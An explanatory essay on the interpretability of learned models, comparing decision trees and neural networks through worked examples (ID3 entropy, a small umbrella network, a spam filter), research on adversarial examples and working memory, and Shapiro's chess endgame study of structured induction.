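# Can People Understand Decision Trees and Neural Networks Learned from Data?

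## What it takes for a person to follow a learned model

Decision trees and neural networks are two kinds of model that a computer can build from examples. Both take in measured properties of a case, called input variables, and return an answer, such as whether a loan applicant is likely to repay or whether a scan shows a tumour. The rule that links inputs to answers comes from a training procedure rather than a programmer. The procedure looks for a rule that fits past cases with known answers, in the hope that it will also hold for new cases. Researchers call this supervised learning, and they use the word interpretability loosely for how well people can understand the resulting models.

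Decision trees have a reputation for being readable and neural networks for being black boxes. The trees behind this reputation tend to be very small.

### A small tree

Shapiro's doctoral thesis on chess endgames, *The Role of Structured Induction in Expert Systems* (1983), introduced decision trees with the problem of when to use an umbrella. The three input variables are the weather, whether the person is sheltered, and whether they are already soaked.

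```
weather
   blustery:  don't use
   dry:       don't use
   wet:       sheltered?
                 yes:  don't use
                 no:   soaked?
                          yes:  don't use
                          no:   use
```

Each variable name marks a test, and each end point, or leaf, gives an answer. Suppose it is wet and someone is standing in the open in dry clothes. The weather test leads down the "wet" branch, the shelter test and the last test both lead to "no", and the case reaches the only leaf that recommends the umbrella. This sequence of tests is the case's path. On a dry day, the path is one test long, and nothing about the person affects the answer.

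The three variables have twelve possible combinations, and a reader can check the tree on all of them in a minute or two. The tree also fits into one sentence: use the umbrella if it is wet and you are neither sheltered nor already soaked.

### How a computer grows a tree

Shapiro worked with a program called ID3. Its inventor, Quinlan, explained it in *Induction of Decision Trees* (1986) with a toy data set of fourteen Saturday mornings. The data set records each morning's outlook, temperature and humidity, whether it was windy, and whether it suited some unspecified activity. Nine of the fourteen did. The program picks one variable, splits the mornings by its values, and then does the same within each group until every group contains only suitable mornings or only unsuitable ones.

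The hard part is deciding which variable to pick. ID3 picks the one that most reduces uncertainty, which it measures as entropy, in bits. For a group with p suitable and n unsuitable mornings, the entropy is

I(p, n) = −(p/(p+n)) · log₂(p/(p+n)) − (n/(p+n)) · log₂(n/(p+n))

This is 0 when all the mornings belong to one class and 1 when the two classes are equally common, as with the toss of a fair coin. For nine and five it comes to 0.410 + 0.530 = 0.940 bits. Splitting on outlook produces three groups:

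| Outlook | Suitable | Unsuitable | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny | 2 | 3 | 0.971 |
| Overcast | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Rain | 3 | 2 | 0.971 |

The remaining uncertainty is the average of these entropies, weighted by each group's share of the mornings: (5/14 × 0.971) + (4/14 × 0) + (5/14 × 0.971) = 0.694. Testing outlook gains 0.940 − 0.694 = 0.246 bits. Humidity would gain 0.151, wind 0.048 and temperature 0.029, so outlook goes at the top of the tree. The overcast group needs no further test because its entropy is 0. Humidity perfectly separates the classes among the sunny mornings, and wind does so among the rainy ones, so the finished tree has three tests and five leaves and doesn't use temperature.

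ID3 evaluates only the next split when it builds a tree. Quinlan reported that it generally finds simple trees but may miss better ones; generating every possible tree and choosing the simplest is feasible only for small problems. ID3 also chooses tests by their gain, which measures how cleanly they sort the training cases, and a specialist might well start with a different test. In one medical task, the criterion selected the patient's age, divided into nine ranges, although specialists judged other variables more relevant. This is partly because dividing a variable's values more finely can never lower its gain, which gives variables with many values an advantage.

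Errors in the data can make a tree larger. When Quinlan supposed that one of the fourteen mornings had the wrong class, the smallest tree that fitted the data grew from eight nodes (tests and leaves together) to twelve. Even splitting on a variable with random values will almost always show some gain, because the resulting groups seldom contain the classes in exactly the same proportions. A learner therefore needs a rule for when to stop splitting. Quinlan used a chi-square test, a standard check for whether two things are related, and let the program split on a variable only if the test could rule out, with very high confidence (for example 99%), that the variable was irrelevant.

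The other common remedy is to grow the tree and then prune it. In *ML interpretability* (2024), the philosopher Tim Räz describes how a family of methods called CART does this. The learner grows the tree to a set size, then replaces tests with leaves until it reaches a chosen balance between size and accuracy. Without such a limit, a tree can grow until it fits any finite data set perfectly, which is why Räz holds that only small trees are interpretable.

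But these limits are meant to improve accuracy on new cases. Quinlan preferred the simpler of two trees because it was more likely to capture real structure in the problem. Even a tree that is as simple as the problem allows can be too big for a reader to follow. For one chess task with 49 yes-or-no variables, a correct tree had about 150 nodes.

### A network with one hidden layer

A neural network can compute the umbrella rule without any branching. It takes the three facts as numbers. The first is 1 for wet weather and 0 for dry or blustery, the second is 1 for sheltered and 0 for not, and the third is 1 for soaked and 0 for not. They go into two units in a middle or "hidden" layer, whose results go to a single output unit. Every unit multiplies each incoming value by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum s through a simple non-linear function.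 One common choice is the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), which maps any number into the range between 0 and 1 (Gureckis Lab, *math for neural networks*).

Give one hidden unit the weights 2, −1.5 and −1 for wet, sheltered and soaked, and a bias of −0.5. For the person standing in the rain in dry clothes,

s = (2 × 1) + (−1.5 × 0) + (−1 × 0) − 0.5 = 1.5

and the sigmoid turns 1.5 into 0.818. Give the other hidden unit the weights −1, 2 and 1.5 and a bias of 0. Its sum is −1 and its value 0.269. The output unit has weights of 3 and −3 for these two values and a bias of −1, so its sum is (3 × 0.818) − (3 × 0.269) − 1 = 0.647, which the sigmoid turns into 0.656. If anything above 0.5 means "use the umbrella", the network agrees with the tree on this case, and it agrees on the other eleven too. (A single unit would be enough for so simple a rule. The extra ones are there to show how layers combine.)

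Eleven numbers define this network, and anyone with a calculator can work out one of its answers in a few minutes. But a reader given only these numbers would need to try the cases one by one, or do some algebra, to find that the network's rule is "wet, and neither sheltered nor soaked".

In practice, a training procedure sets the weights. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, described one that repeatedly adjusts the weights to shrink the difference between the network's output and the desired one. Suppose the desired output for the case above is 1, so the network's output of 0.656 is too low by 0.344, and the error to reduce is half the square of that gap. The correction to the weight of 3 that joins the first hidden unit to the output is then the gap (0.344), times the sensitivity of the output unit (0.656 × 0.344 = 0.226), times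 the value coming in from the hidden unit (0.818), or about 0.06. With a step size of 1, the weight moves from 3 to 3.06, and this change raises the output for this case from 0.656 to about 0.67. For weights in earlier layers, the procedure carries the error backwards through the network, which is why it is called backpropagation. Training repeats this for all the weights over many cases.

*Learning representations by back-propagating errors* reports that hidden units come to represent important features of the task as the weights change. The training procedure doesn't name these features. A test in a tree refers to a variable that somebody chose to measure, whereas a hidden unit mixes all the variables in whatever proportions reduced the error, so someone has to work out afterwards what the mixture means, if anything.

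### Four senses of understanding

People can mean quite different things when they call a tree understandable and a network opaque. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2018) separates several of these meanings, and its distinctions are now commonly used.

The strictest is simulatability, which requires that a person can take in the whole model and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation from the input to the answer. The umbrella tree passes easily, and so does the umbrella network if pencil and paper are allowed. Lipton granted that "reasonable" is subjective, but human capacity is limited enough that estimates of it can differ by only a few orders of magnitude, and a sufficiently deep tree fails under any of them. Shapiro had set a similar standard in 1983, which he called "brain-compatible". It requires that a person can understand the representation and check it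 by mentally applying it to any given case. He thought that almost all computer programs of the time failed the mental check.

Decomposability is a weaker standard, which requires only that each part of the model make sense by itself, including the input variables, the weights or thresholds, and the individual calculations. A test such as "diastolic blood pressure over 150" makes sense by itself. A model with obscure input variables doesn't meet the standard, even if its structure is tidy. Parts that look meaningful can also mislead. In Lipton's example, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

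A person can also understand the training method, which Lipton called algorithmic transparency. For a linear model, a single weighted sum of the input variables, one can prove that training arrives at a unique solution. Lipton saw no comparable guarantee for deep networks. A person can understand the training method and still know nothing about the rule it produced. For example, the entropy calculation above can be explained in a page, but it doesn't indicate which 150 nodes training will produce from a chess data set.

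A post hoc explanation is an account of a model's answers, added after training without changing the model or reducing its accuracy. It might be a sentence, a picture that highlights the most influential pixels, or a list of similar past cases. An explanation is faithful if it describes what the model computes, but a plausible explanation may not be faithful. Lipton discusses a system in which one model chooses actions and another, trained on explanations from human players, puts the strategy into words. Its explanations can sound right without describing how the first model chose. Lipton adds that people's explanations may have the same problem, since people may decide by one process and explain their decisions by another.

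### One answer or the whole model

This still leaves open how much of the model someone needs to understand. If every path in a tree has ten yes-or-no tests, a person can follow one answer by working through ten tests, but the whole tree has 1,023 tests and 1,024 leaves. Lipton noted this difference between the size of a tree and the length of a path, and suggested that there might be two corresponding versions of simulatability. A rejected loan applicant may care only about her own path, while a hospital deciding whether to adopt a model has to consider the answers it would give for future patients.

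Räz explains why it is particularly hard to get from understanding one answer to understanding the whole model when the model is a tree. In a linear model, raising a variable by one unit has the same effect everywhere, so a reader who knows how the model behaves around one case knows how it behaves around all of them. A tree's behaviour in one region implies nothing about its behaviour elsewhere. Someone who has followed a hundred different paths through the large tree above has learned about a hundred leaves and still has 924 to learn about. Networks present a similar difficulty. Lipton warned that the picture of influential pixels for one image may look very different after a single pixel changes. Small trees have one advantage here, because a reader can ignore every variable they never test, however many the data set contained. For example, a reader can follow the tree for Saturday mornings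 without knowing the temperature.

### How much a person can hold in mind

Whether a person can follow a model "as a whole" and "in reasonable time" depends partly on human limits, some of which psychologists have measured. *The Magical Number Seven* (Miller, 1956) reviewed experiments in which people heard a list and repeated it back, and put the span of immediate memory at about seven items, with around nine for binary digits and five for one-syllable words. Miller suspected that the number seven itself was "a pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence". The limit applies to chunks, his term for familiar units, and people can enlarge their chunks with practice. One experimenter, Sidney Smith, practiced grouping binary digits under new names until he could repeat about forty digits in a row.

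Later work has tended to lower the figure. Cowan (2001), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, argued that when experiments prevent people from rehearsing items or combining them, the limit averages about four chunks. Cowan gives the example of the letters "fbicbsibmirs", which are twelve separate items to most readers but four chunks to anyone who spots FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS.

Researchers still disagree about the capacity of working memory. Morra, Patella and Muscella (2024), in *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, compared a task that usually yields estimates near four with one that yields higher estimates, and found a gap of one unit. They concluded that both tasks draw on the same capacity, but that people doing the first task use one unit for the procedure they are carrying out. Other researchers doubt that there is a fixed number of places. *Adaptive chunking improves effective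 working memory capacity* describes the "resource" theory, in which people can hold any number of items but remember each one less precisely as more are added.

Whether people can hold four items in mind or seven matters less for following a model than what they have to hold. Cowan left out of his estimates any task in which people must store intermediate results while they work, because the storage uses up capacity. This is why it is difficult to compare each item in a series with the one three places back. Running a network in one's head is a similar task. Even with the umbrella network, a person must keep 0.818 and 0.269 in mind while working out the output, and a hidden layer of a hundred units would produce a hundred such values. Following a path through a tree is much easier, since the reader can carry out each test, forget it, and remember only the current place in the tree.

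Saying what the path means is harder, because the reader has to consider the conditions together. The psychologist Graeme Halford and colleagues tested something close to this in *How many variables can humans process?* (2005). They asked people to interpret graphs of statistical interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on the values of the others, so people had little scope to split the problem into smaller ones. Accuracy and speed fell significantly between three variables and four, and with five variables people did no better than chance. According to the University of Queensland (2005), the participants were thirty academics, some of whom said that with four variables everything "fell apart" and they had to go back. A path with five tests is not necessarily a five-way interaction, and a reader can often take it piece by piece. But working out how the last test changes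 the significance of the earlier ones is much the same kind of problem.

These limits apply only to what a person can follow unaided, and a printed diagram, a pencil and plenty of time relax them considerably. Prior knowledge also relaxes them. If five tests on a path add up to a condition that a doctor already recognises, the doctor may hold them in memory as one item rather than as five unrelated thresholds.

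## Why optimisation over many variables yields rules people cannot follow

Limits on memory explain why people struggle with large models, but not why a learned rule can stay puzzling after someone has laid out every part of it. Jenna Burrell, who studied technology and society at the University of California, Berkeley, offered an explanation for this in *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016).

Burrell noticed that people who call an algorithm opaque may be making any of three complaints. The first is that companies and governments keep their algorithms secret, to protect a commercial advantage or to stop people from gaming the system. The second is that most of the public lacks the specialist skill of reading code. The third is that training a machine learning model optimises over a great many variables at once, while people reason about a few things at a time and want those things to mean something.

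Disclosure, or an auditor bound to confidentiality, can deal with secrecy, and education can deal with technical illiteracy, but these remedies do not help with the mismatch between optimisation and human reasoning. An expert may have the training program, the data and all the final weights and still be unable to say why the model gave its answer. Burrell pointed out that the program may be clear and the data manageable on their own, and that the difficulty arises when the program processes the data.

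### A digit recogniser

Burrell's first example is a neural network that recognises handwritten digits in images of 8×8 pixels. Its inputs are the brightness values of the 64 pixels, which feed 25 hidden units, and these feed ten output units, one for each digit. The network has (64 × 25) + 25 + (25 × 10) + 10 = 1,885 weights and biases, about 170 times as many as the umbrella network.

Most people would say that an 8 has two closed loops and that a 7 has a horizontal bar and a slanting stroke. None of the network's 25 hidden units has weights that match a loop, a bar or any other stroke a person would name. Each unit has 64 incoming weights, and when these are printed as a small picture, with a shade for each weight, the pictures show only blotches.

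Training does not favour strokes that people can name, because the error it reduces depends only on the final output. If six units share the work of detecting a loop, and each also does part of several other jobs, the error is the same as if one unit detected the loop alone. Training also starts from random weights, so a second run on the same images produces different hidden units that read digits about as well. Some of this difference is only in the order of the units, which can be arranged in about 1.6 × 10²⁵ ways without changing any answers, provided each unit keeps its weights. But a new random start generally produces different blotches too, so whatever a researcher learns about unit 12 may hold for one run only.

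However, a unit that matches no stroke might still do something a patient researcher could describe, and a picture of its weights can't rule that out.

### A spam filter with every weight in view

Someone might blame the hidden layer for all this. Burrell's other example has no hidden layer. It is a linear spam filter with a vocabulary of 1,899 words, and it computes

score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₈₉₉x₁₈₉₉

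where each x is 1 if the email contains the word and 0 if it doesn't, each w is the word's weight, and b is a constant. If the score is above a threshold, the email is spam.

Burrell tested the spam filter on a familiar kind of fraud, in which a stranger writes from Nigeria about a fortune and asks for help moving it. A person would recognise the fraud at once, and would probably mention the stranger, the implausible sum and the country. The filter also classified the email as spam, but it gave "our" a weight of 0.50 and "Nigeria" a weight of about zero. When Burrell deleted "please" and the mention of money, the filter no longer classified the email as spam, although a person would still recognise the fraud.

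This case matters more than the digit recogniser because the usual explanations for why people cannot follow a model do not apply. The weights are not secret, the arithmetic is addition, and the input variables are ordinary English words. The filter also has the regularity that Räz values in linear models, since a word contributes the same amount whatever else the email contains. Anyone with a spreadsheet could check how the filter classified an email and work out which deletions would change the result.

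But the result is still hard to turn into an explanation. Suppose an email scores 0.3 above the spam threshold, and twelve of its words each weigh slightly more than 0.1. Deleting any three of the twelve would change the classification, so "It is spam because of these three words" is equally true of 220 different sets of three. A person who hears one of these explanations learns very little about the rule. The full explanation is that a hundred or so small weights add up to more than the threshold.

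The individual weights are no more helpful. A weight near zero for "Nigeria" might mean that the word was rare in the training emails, that it was equally common in spam and ordinary mail, or that other words already carried the same information. Like the weight for vaccination in the flu model, the weight for "Nigeria" depends on which other variables are present.

Räz thinks this last problem is real but concerns the relation between a model and the world. He asks whether people can grasp the function the model computes, and he thinks any kind of model becomes less interpretable as the number of input variables grows. The spam filter is still fairly interpretable in this sense, because its form is so simple. Burrell, however, wanted an explanation of the verdict in terms of what the email means. The filter doesn't provide one, since its training only required the sum to fall on the correct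 side of a threshold.

### Patterns that people cannot see

Unlike the spam filter, whose variables all have names, an image network can rely on patterns that people have no name for and don't notice. Researchers discovered this through adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes chosen to make a model give the wrong answer. An altered photograph of a bear may look the same to a person, while the network's answer changes to "truck".

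A sum over many variables can be fragile because small changes to each variable can add up to a large change in the total. A small colour image of 32×32 pixels has 3,072 brightness values, each between 0 and 1. A simple model could multiply each value by a weight of either 0.1 or −0.1 and add up the results. If each value then shifts by 8/255, or about 0.03, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative, the score rises by 3,072 × 0.1 × 0.0314, or about 9.6. If the directions of the shifts were random, they would mostly cancel, and the score would typically move by about 0.17. A real network isn't a plain sum, but tiny effects can accumulate in it in the same way.

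For some years, most researchers regarded adversarial examples as a malfunction. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that the changes work because they alter patterns that really do predict the answer. They defined a feature very broadly, as any function f that turns an image x into a number, such as a measure of how furry the image looks. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

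average of y · f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if it still agrees after an adversary has made the worst small change δ that the rules allow:

average of the minimum over δ of y · f(x + δ) ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A non-robust feature passes the first test but fails the second. Ordinary training does not apply the second test, so it uses any feature that lowers the error, without favouring features such as a tail or a pair of ears.

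To show that such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled to people. For each image, they picked a class at random, changed the pixels very slightly until an existing network assigned the image to that class, and used that class as the new label. A clear picture of a dog might therefore be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on this set and tested it on normal images with correct labels. They also tried a harder version in which the new label depended on the old one, so that, for example, every dog was labelled "cat". What people can see in those training images consistently points to the wrong answer.

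| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Normal images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, labels shifted by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would give 10% accuracy. The bottom row is the most convincing because, with the fixed rule, any visible information would make the network worse on the test, whereas with random labels a little visible information about the new class might leak into the altered images.

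If this is right, such a network is hard to explain. An explanation that mentions only ears and tails will make sense to people but leave out part of what the network uses, while a complete one will refer to patterns that look like noise. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that an explanation can't be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network while the network relies on these features, and that the problem has to be fixed during training. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical discussion of the result, suggests that people may miss the patterns because our eyesight is too coarse or because we can't take in fine detail spread across a whole image.

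Later researchers have narrowed the claim in several ways. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked whether the patterns help with anything other than learning labels. They trained networks on images that contained only robust or only non-robust features, using four methods, three of which need no labels (one has the network fill in hidden parts of an image). They then measured how well the trained networks served for classification, compared with networks trained on normal images. On CIFAR-10, training on the robust images kept 79% of the normal performance under the method that suited them least, and training on the non-robust images only 31%. Li and colleagues therefore regard the patterns as shortcuts tied to one way of training. This counts against the idea that the patterns reflect a deeper truth about dogs and cats, but it does little to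 help someone explain a classifier that learned from labels, because the shortcuts work for that kind of training.

These features don't account for every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues had already allowed for other causes, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls examples that don't directly exploit predictive patterns "adversarial bugs". Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, attribute adversarial examples to the way a network represents features internally. A network can represent more features than it has units if the features overlap, and an attacker can then disturb one feature by slightly changing many others that share its units. In small artificial networks, more overlap made attacks more effective, and training against attacks reduced the overlap. In a full-sized image network, they could show only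 that this training reduced overlap, which they measured indirectly. Their account offers more hope for explanation, because the noise-like patterns might be mixtures of features that people could understand once they were separated.

The best-supported part of the original finding is that ordinary networks gain accuracy from patterns people can't interpret. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, repeated the mislabelling experiment on five sets of small medical images. Networks that could learn only from non-robust features reached 59% accuracy on tissue slides, where guessing would give 11%, and 82% on chest images for pneumonia, where guessing would give 50%. On the tissue slides, a network free to use all features scored 89%, while one whose training discouraged non-robust features scored 76%. But when the researchers blurred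 or otherwise distorted the slides, the first network scored 25% and the second 46%. A hospital with stable equipment would therefore lose accuracy by insisting on features a radiologist could recognise, but one with varying image quality might gain accuracy.

These patterns can also cause errors in images nobody has tampered with. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared an ordinary network with an attack-resistant one on 50,000 unmodified photographs. The ordinary network was wrong and the resistant one right on 2,140 of them. Any two networks will disagree on some images, so this count alone is weak evidence that fine detail caused the errors. But after the fine detail was filtered out of those 2,140 photographs, the ordinary network got up to 32% of them right. Transplanting the fine detail into other images reproduced the wrong answer in only 0.17% of cases. The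 detail rarely misled the network outside the picture it came from, so there is no separate pattern that a person could be shown as the cause of the error.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, tried to measure how much the images a network assigns to a class differ from those a person would. They started with random noise, adjusted it until a network was over 90% confident that it showed, say, a cat, and repeated this many times. The resulting images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, while photographs of a single class varied in about 10 or 20, depending on the measure. The comparison probably exaggerates the gap, because people also recognise cats in cartoons and woodcuts, which a set of photographs leaves out. Still, most of the images the network confidently classifies as cats look like static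 to a person. Among 18 networks, the ones that best resisted attacks had lower-dimensional classes, but even these had far more dimensions than the photographs.

### Whether trees escape the problem

Burrell's argument about optimisation over many variables also applies to trees, because they too result from optimisation. If ID3 had learned from the same emails, the tree might test for the word "our" and then for "please". For the digits, it would test whether one pixel was dark, then another. A reader could easily follow any path, but would learn no more about fraud or closed loops than from the weights. ID3 showed a mild form of this problem in a medical task, where it favoured the patient's age against the judgement of specialists. Trees have still had distinguished defenders, who make rather different claims for them.

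The statistician Leo Breiman helped invent CART and the random forest, a tree ensemble in which many trees vote. In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) gave single trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. He gave random forests an A+ for prediction but an F for interpretability, since nobody can trace a vote among a hundred trees. Breiman took this to be a general conflict between accuracy and simplicity, and he favoured accuracy. In his view, a model should provide reliable information about how the variables relate to the outcome, and people can extract that information from a complicated model without reading it. The A+ for single trees was an expert's judgement rather than a measurement of how well readers understood them, and it applied to trees that CART had built one split at a time.

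In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagine a bank whose mortgage algorithm is not supposed to consider race, yet its approval rate for black applicants keeps falling. If the algorithm is a complicated neural network, finding out why may be nearly impossible. They call a learner based on decision trees or Bayesian networks (diagrams of how variables depend on one another) "much more transparent to programmer inspection". An auditor might discover, for example, that it uses the applicants' addresses. *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, an article from MIRI, the research institute Yudkowsky co-founded, relies on this passage in its comparison of methods.

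Their claim is modest, and it holds up fairly well against Burrell's argument. An auditor who suspects one variable, such as address, doesn't need to understand the whole tree. A computer can search the tests in a tree of any size for the word "address", and the auditor can then see which applicants reach those tests. In a typical network, every input variable has some weight into every hidden unit, so the auditor learns nothing by finding "address" there. Even with a tree, the auditor has to know something about the city to see that an address can stand in for race.

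The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that people should not use black boxes for decisions such as bail or medical treatment if an interpretable model can do the job. She called a model interpretable if its form obeys constraints, such as a limit on size, that make it useful to the people concerned. It may be a small tree, a short list of rules, or a scoring sheet with a few whole-number points. Rudin also objected to relying on post hoc explanations of black boxes. If an explanation matched the black box on every case, it could replace the black box. Otherwise it is wrong on some cases, and the user can't tell which. She rejected Breiman's conflict between accuracy and simplicity for data with meaningful variables, citing evidence that small models often predict about as well as complex ones on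 such data.

The condition that variables be meaningful excludes Burrell's digits, since a pixel's brightness means nothing by itself. The spam filter is a harder case because its variables are words, but the evidence is spread thinly over hundreds of them. Rudin would have to answer Burrell that optimisation can also aim for readability. One can penalise a model for every extra variable and see how much accuracy it loses. Sometimes it will lose a lot, and then one still faces the choice Breiman described.

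In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton argued against the tradition of ranking model types, denying that linear models, rule systems or trees are interpretable by nature. He said that a deep tree may be less transparent than a compact network. The earlier tree with ten tests on every path supports him when a person has to read the whole model. Writing down a variable and a threshold for each test and an answer for each leaf takes 3,070 entries, compared with 1,885 for the digit network. But the defenders of trees are right that a single case is easier to follow in the tree, where a person works out an answer with ten comparisons, compared with 1,850 multiplications in the network.

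Räz reports, and accepts the substance of, another of his complaints, that a simple model may need carefully prepared input variables to match the accuracy of a complex one, and that the preparation can be hard to understand. A tree may be short only because someone first condensed two years of bank records into a "stability index". The complexity is then in the variables instead of the tests, and a reader of the tree won't see it.

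### Whether people are any more transparent

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), the philosopher John Zerilli and his colleagues argued that critics hold algorithms to a standard that human decision-makers don't meet. Judges and doctors can't inspect the processes in their brains, and evidence from psychology supports Lipton's suspicion that the reasons people give may not be the causes of their decisions. We normally ask judges and doctors to justify their decisions in terms of beliefs, aims and evidence. Zerilli and his colleagues thought that explanations of algorithms should be of the same kind, rather than accounts of the machinery.

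Their premise is sound. Lipton also remarked that humans have none of the forms of transparency he defined. In some ways a model is easier to examine than a person. Burrell could delete two things from an email and rerun the filter with everything else unchanged, but a judge can't rehear a case with one fact changed and no memory of the first hearing.

But people have a different advantage, because they share categories with whoever is asking. When a radiologist says that a shadow has an irregular edge, a colleague can look at the edge and disagree. This is a partial check on the decision even if the remark doesn't describe what went on in the radiologist's brain. Lipton also suggested that people may reasonably hand over control to a model if it errs only where humans err too. We can roughly predict when a tired doctor is likely to go wrong, but this is much harder for a network that depends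 on patterns we can't see.

Human vision responds to some of the same patterns as networks, but much more weakly. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) showed people two almost identical versions of one photograph and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. One version contained a faint change that pushed networks towards "cat". In some of the experiments, the photograph was of something else entirely. Over three experiments with nearly 1,200 participants and no time limit, people picked the changed version about four to six percentage points more often than chance. This is a small bias in a forced choice, whereas the networks change their answer completely. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* reports, mostly for images with more obvious distortions, that agreement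 between people and networks fell to near chance once the experimenters controlled for the choice of images and of possible answers.

The proposal by Zerilli and colleagues also assumes that an explanation in terms of ordinary reasons exists. For a small tree that uses meaningful variables, one often does. For the spam filter, one can give hundreds of such explanations and has no reason to prefer any of them. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, an explanation of an image network's answer in terms of ordinary reasons will leave out some of the patterns that produced it.

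## A chess study in which correct trees made no sense to experts

Chess endgames are a fairer test of whether trees are readable than pixels or the words of an email. In the late 1970s, Quinlan asked chess experts which features of a position mattered and used those features as input variables for ID3. A computer can work out the right answer for every position in a small ending, so ID3 could learn from complete, error-free data. The resulting trees were correct for every position.

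Gaines, in *Structured and Unstructured Induction with EDAGs*, quotes Quinlan on a decision tree that was correct and ran efficiently. Donald Michie, an artificial intelligence researcher at Edinburgh, had reported that chess experts could not make sense of any part of it and experienced "just a total blackout". Michie and Quinlan agreed that such a tree did not count as knowledge, a word they reserved for correct descriptions that a person can take in and use.

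Shapiro, who wrote his thesis at Edinburgh, gave a practical reason to care whether people understand a system's decisions. In 1975 output at the Hoogovens steel mill dropped abruptly after the company installed a highly automated control system. An 18-month study found that the operators didn't fully understand how the system made its decisions. They waited until something was plainly going wrong and then intervened too late, and output fell below that of mills with traditional controls.

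### The human window

Michie thought a correct method could be beyond a person if it needed too much calculation or too much memory. He called the range between these extremes the "human window".

The ending of king and pawn against king, which Shapiro studied first, illustrates both extremes. A program could determine whether White wins by searching every line of play. The longest wins take 19 moves by each side, and there are about eight legal moves at each turn, so a naive search could visit 8³⁸, or about 2 × 10³⁴, positions to judge a single one. The program would be short and need hardly any memory. Alternatively, a program could work backwards from the won positions once and store the answer for each of the 83,622 positions with Black to move. A computer could then look up any answer, but nobody could memorise the table. Michie's *Human Window on the World* (1985) described a larger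 table, built by Kenneth Thompson of Bell Laboratories, that gave the right move for each of four million positions in the ending of king and queen against king and rook.

Trees lie between these extremes. Shapiro's rule for the pawn ending took about half as much memory as the table and about four times as long to classify a position. ID3's trees were also good compromises for a computer. Michie (1982) reported that Quinlan's best hand-written program was about 30% less efficient than ID3's tree on one chess problem. On a harder problem, Michie reported a difference of 400%.

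But ID3's trees were not understandable, even though using them took only moderate memory and calculation. A reader may need only a dozen simple tests to classify any position and still have no idea why those tests belong together.

### An ending with 209,718 positions

Shapiro wanted to know whether ID3 could produce a rule that was both complete and, by his standard, "brain-compatible". His main test was an ending in which White has a king and a pawn on a7, one step from becoming a queen, and Black has a king and a rook. White can win 129,825 (62%) of the 209,718 legal positions with White to move. None of the chess books Shapiro consulted covered this ending. The masters he asked thought nobody could ever write a complete rule for it, because they could not consciously inspect most of what they knew.

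The input variables were 36 properties of a position, such as whether the white king is in check or whether White can safely capture the rook. All but one had yes-or-no values. Many positions share the same values on all 36, which left 3,196 distinct combinations. ID3 built a tree from a few of these, added some of the cases that the tree got wrong, and built a new tree, repeating this until there were no errors left.

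Shapiro ran this procedure fifty times with different settings. All fifty trees were correct on every position, and they averaged 95.6 nodes. The smallest had 82 nodes (40 tests and 42 leaves), and ID3 needed only 175 examples to learn it.

Michie called the tree "an end-game theory for Martians" in *Problem Decomposition and the Learning of Skills*, though a chess player could understand any one of its 40 tests. The longest path starts with whether White can safely capture the rook, whether a black piece controls the promotion square, whether the white king is in check, and whether the pawn would attack the black king when it promotes, followed by eleven more tests. Nine of the variables appear in two separate parts of the tree.

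### Dividing the problem as a chess player would

Shapiro's remedy, structured induction, had experts divide the problem before ID3 learned anything. Since the pawn is one step from promotion, White fails to win only if something delays the promotion and Black can exploit the delay. The experts could name the kinds of delay that mattered. A property that a programmer could code directly became an input variable, and any other property became a smaller problem with its own variables.

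ID3 then learned a tree for each small problem, starting from the bottom, and each finished tree became a single variable in the tree above it. This suited the experts, who could choose informative examples and say which properties they needed to know, but not how they combined these properties into a verdict. They left that part to ID3.

The result was nine trees on four levels. The top one has five tests:

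| Test, in order | Answer if yes | Positions settled |
|---|---|---|
| Can White safely capture the rook? | Won | 21,391 |
| Is there a simple delay to promoting the pawn? | Not won | 43,663 |
| Does a black piece control the promotion square? | Not won | 36,081 |
| Is White in stalemate? | Not won | 48 |
| Is there a good delayed skewer threat? | Not won | 101 |
| None of these | Won | 108,434 |

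In a skewer, the rook attacks the king along a line, and when the king moves away, the rook captures the piece behind it. "Simple delay" has its own tree, which tests for a threat of checkmate, a white king on the promotion square, a check, a double attack and a hidden check. "Double attack" also has its own tree.

The nine trees have 108 nodes in total, more than the single opaque tree, and need nearly a fifth more computation to classify a position. Both versions give the same answer for every position. The nine trees must therefore be easier to read because of where the experts divided the problem and what they called the parts, not because the model is smaller or the function simpler. In Miller's terms, a player who already knows what a double attack is can hold it in mind as one chunk, even though defining it takes two trees and a dozen tests.

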